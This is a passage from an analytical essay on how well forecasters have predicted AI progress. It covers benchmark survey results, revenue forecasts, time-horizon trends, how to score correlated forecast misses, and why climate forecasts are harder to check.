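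The trend is also hard to extend because difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, which managed 4-minute tasks, may have come from passing through this easier range. That was a good reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth has not slowed so far, since a doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold a year.

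### Forecasts that came close

The best evidence that people can forecast AI progress comes from the 421-person survey about 2025 benchmarks mentioned earlier. Epoch AI gives these medians and results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
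| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

All five medians were much closer to the actual results than a forecast of no change. Timing helped, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% soon after the survey opened, and people who answered late could take this into account. Even from that level, 40% was an excellent forecast.

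These forecasters did worse on other subjects. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew nearly fivefold. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

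The survey included four questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting independently and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Nobody could score the fourth question because OpenAI dropped the category.

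The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most participants through its newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 forecast benchmarks no more accurately than those who expected it later, and if anything slightly less accurately. As in the 2022 tournament, neither side of the long-term argument was clearly better at short-term forecasts.

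### Todd's scorecard

Todd scored forecasts from the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in that scenario.

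Three of Todd's own five formal forecasts fell within the stated ranges. The other two underestimated progress, including a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Todd blames two errors. Progress had sped up after 2024, and since nobody knew whether this would last, Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated benchmark gains as additive when they are closer to multiplicative. A score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20%, rather than rise to 12%.

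This record is useful but isn't a systematic score, because Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and was looking back at a period of rapid progress. Some cautious forecasts also came true. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there have been none. Naam's figures on real research work also support the more cautious forecasts. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completed reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

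### Many misses, few tests

The ten or twenty misses in these results are not enough to conclude that AI forecasters are hopeless, because the misses are not separate pieces of evidence. As with seed questions, AI results tend to rise together. Epoch AI suggests that benchmark scores may all reflect the same general ability.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten benchmarks a 20% chance of passing some high score, and all ten pass. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the chance of this would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, and the result would discredit the forecaster. If all ten depended on whether one fast trend continued, the chance would be 20%. The average Brier score is 0.64 in both cases.

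The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic after October 2025 seems to have affected several forecast outcomes at once, although Zvi reports an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anyone who failed to foresee it would have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, and growth in task lengths and revenue.

Forecasts from different periods are better evidence, because a trend that surprises people once should not surprise them again. Superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress from 2022 to 2025, and did so again for 2026. In a third case, the Millennium Prize forecasts, AI researchers in 2024 and LEAP's experts in 2025 both predicted too late a date for the event. These tests are few and they overlap, but they all suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress. The main exception is the AI Digest survey, whose participants already had unusually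 high expectations.

Organisers can reduce the problem by grouping related questions and averaging the scores within each group first. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey would then count as one result, revenue as a second and public concern as a third. The forecasters were about right on the benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

### When an event comes early

One early event doesn't refute a whole probability distribution. If the 20% probability in LEAP's 2030 forecast was spread evenly over the period, the forecast assigned a probability of about 4% to the time before the Riemann hypothesis was proved.

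The early date is still evidence against the slower forecasters. A cautious forecaster might have given the event a 4% chance by November 2026, and a bolder one 40%. After the proof, a reader who had been 90% sure that the cautious forecaster understood AI better should consider the two about equally believable. But a reader who had been 99% sure would still be about 91% sure.

Checking date forecasts before their deadlines can also mislead. Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert gives each of 100 milestones a 4% chance of arriving by late 2026. About four will arrive, and anyone who looks only at those four will think the forecasts were much too slow. A fair check has to include the milestones that haven't arrived yet. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* did this for the 32 narrower milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Six years after the survey, it judged that the researchers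 had got the pace of progress "just right" overall. Forecasts of a value on a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2025, avoid this problem because they can all be checked on that date, whether progress is fast or slow.

### Why climate forecasts are harder to check

AI forecasters can learn within a year or two whether they were right, but most of the climate scientists in Morgan's studies will never find out. Nobody can directly measure the aerosol forcing of 2005, and Morgan and Keith's question about climate sensitivity extends 200 years into the future. Experts also judged how likely it was that the Atlantic circulation would collapse under three different amounts of warming. At most one of those amounts can occur by 2100, so the forecasts for the others can never be scored.

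Climate researchers can only compare old judgements with newer estimates, as with the IPCC's ranges for aerosols. But they have an advantage over AI forecasters, because later improvements in satellites or models can add evidence about the aerosol forcing of 2005, while AI benchmarks become less useful as scores approach the maximum. With a score of 94%, FrontierMath can measure little future progress, so forecasters have to start again with a harder test whose past trend is short or unknown.

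The 2022 tournament will eventually allow a more direct comparison, because its participants forecast both climate and AI. In 2030, researchers can check the forecasts of the rise in global surface temperature and of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will have, and the experts gave 9%.
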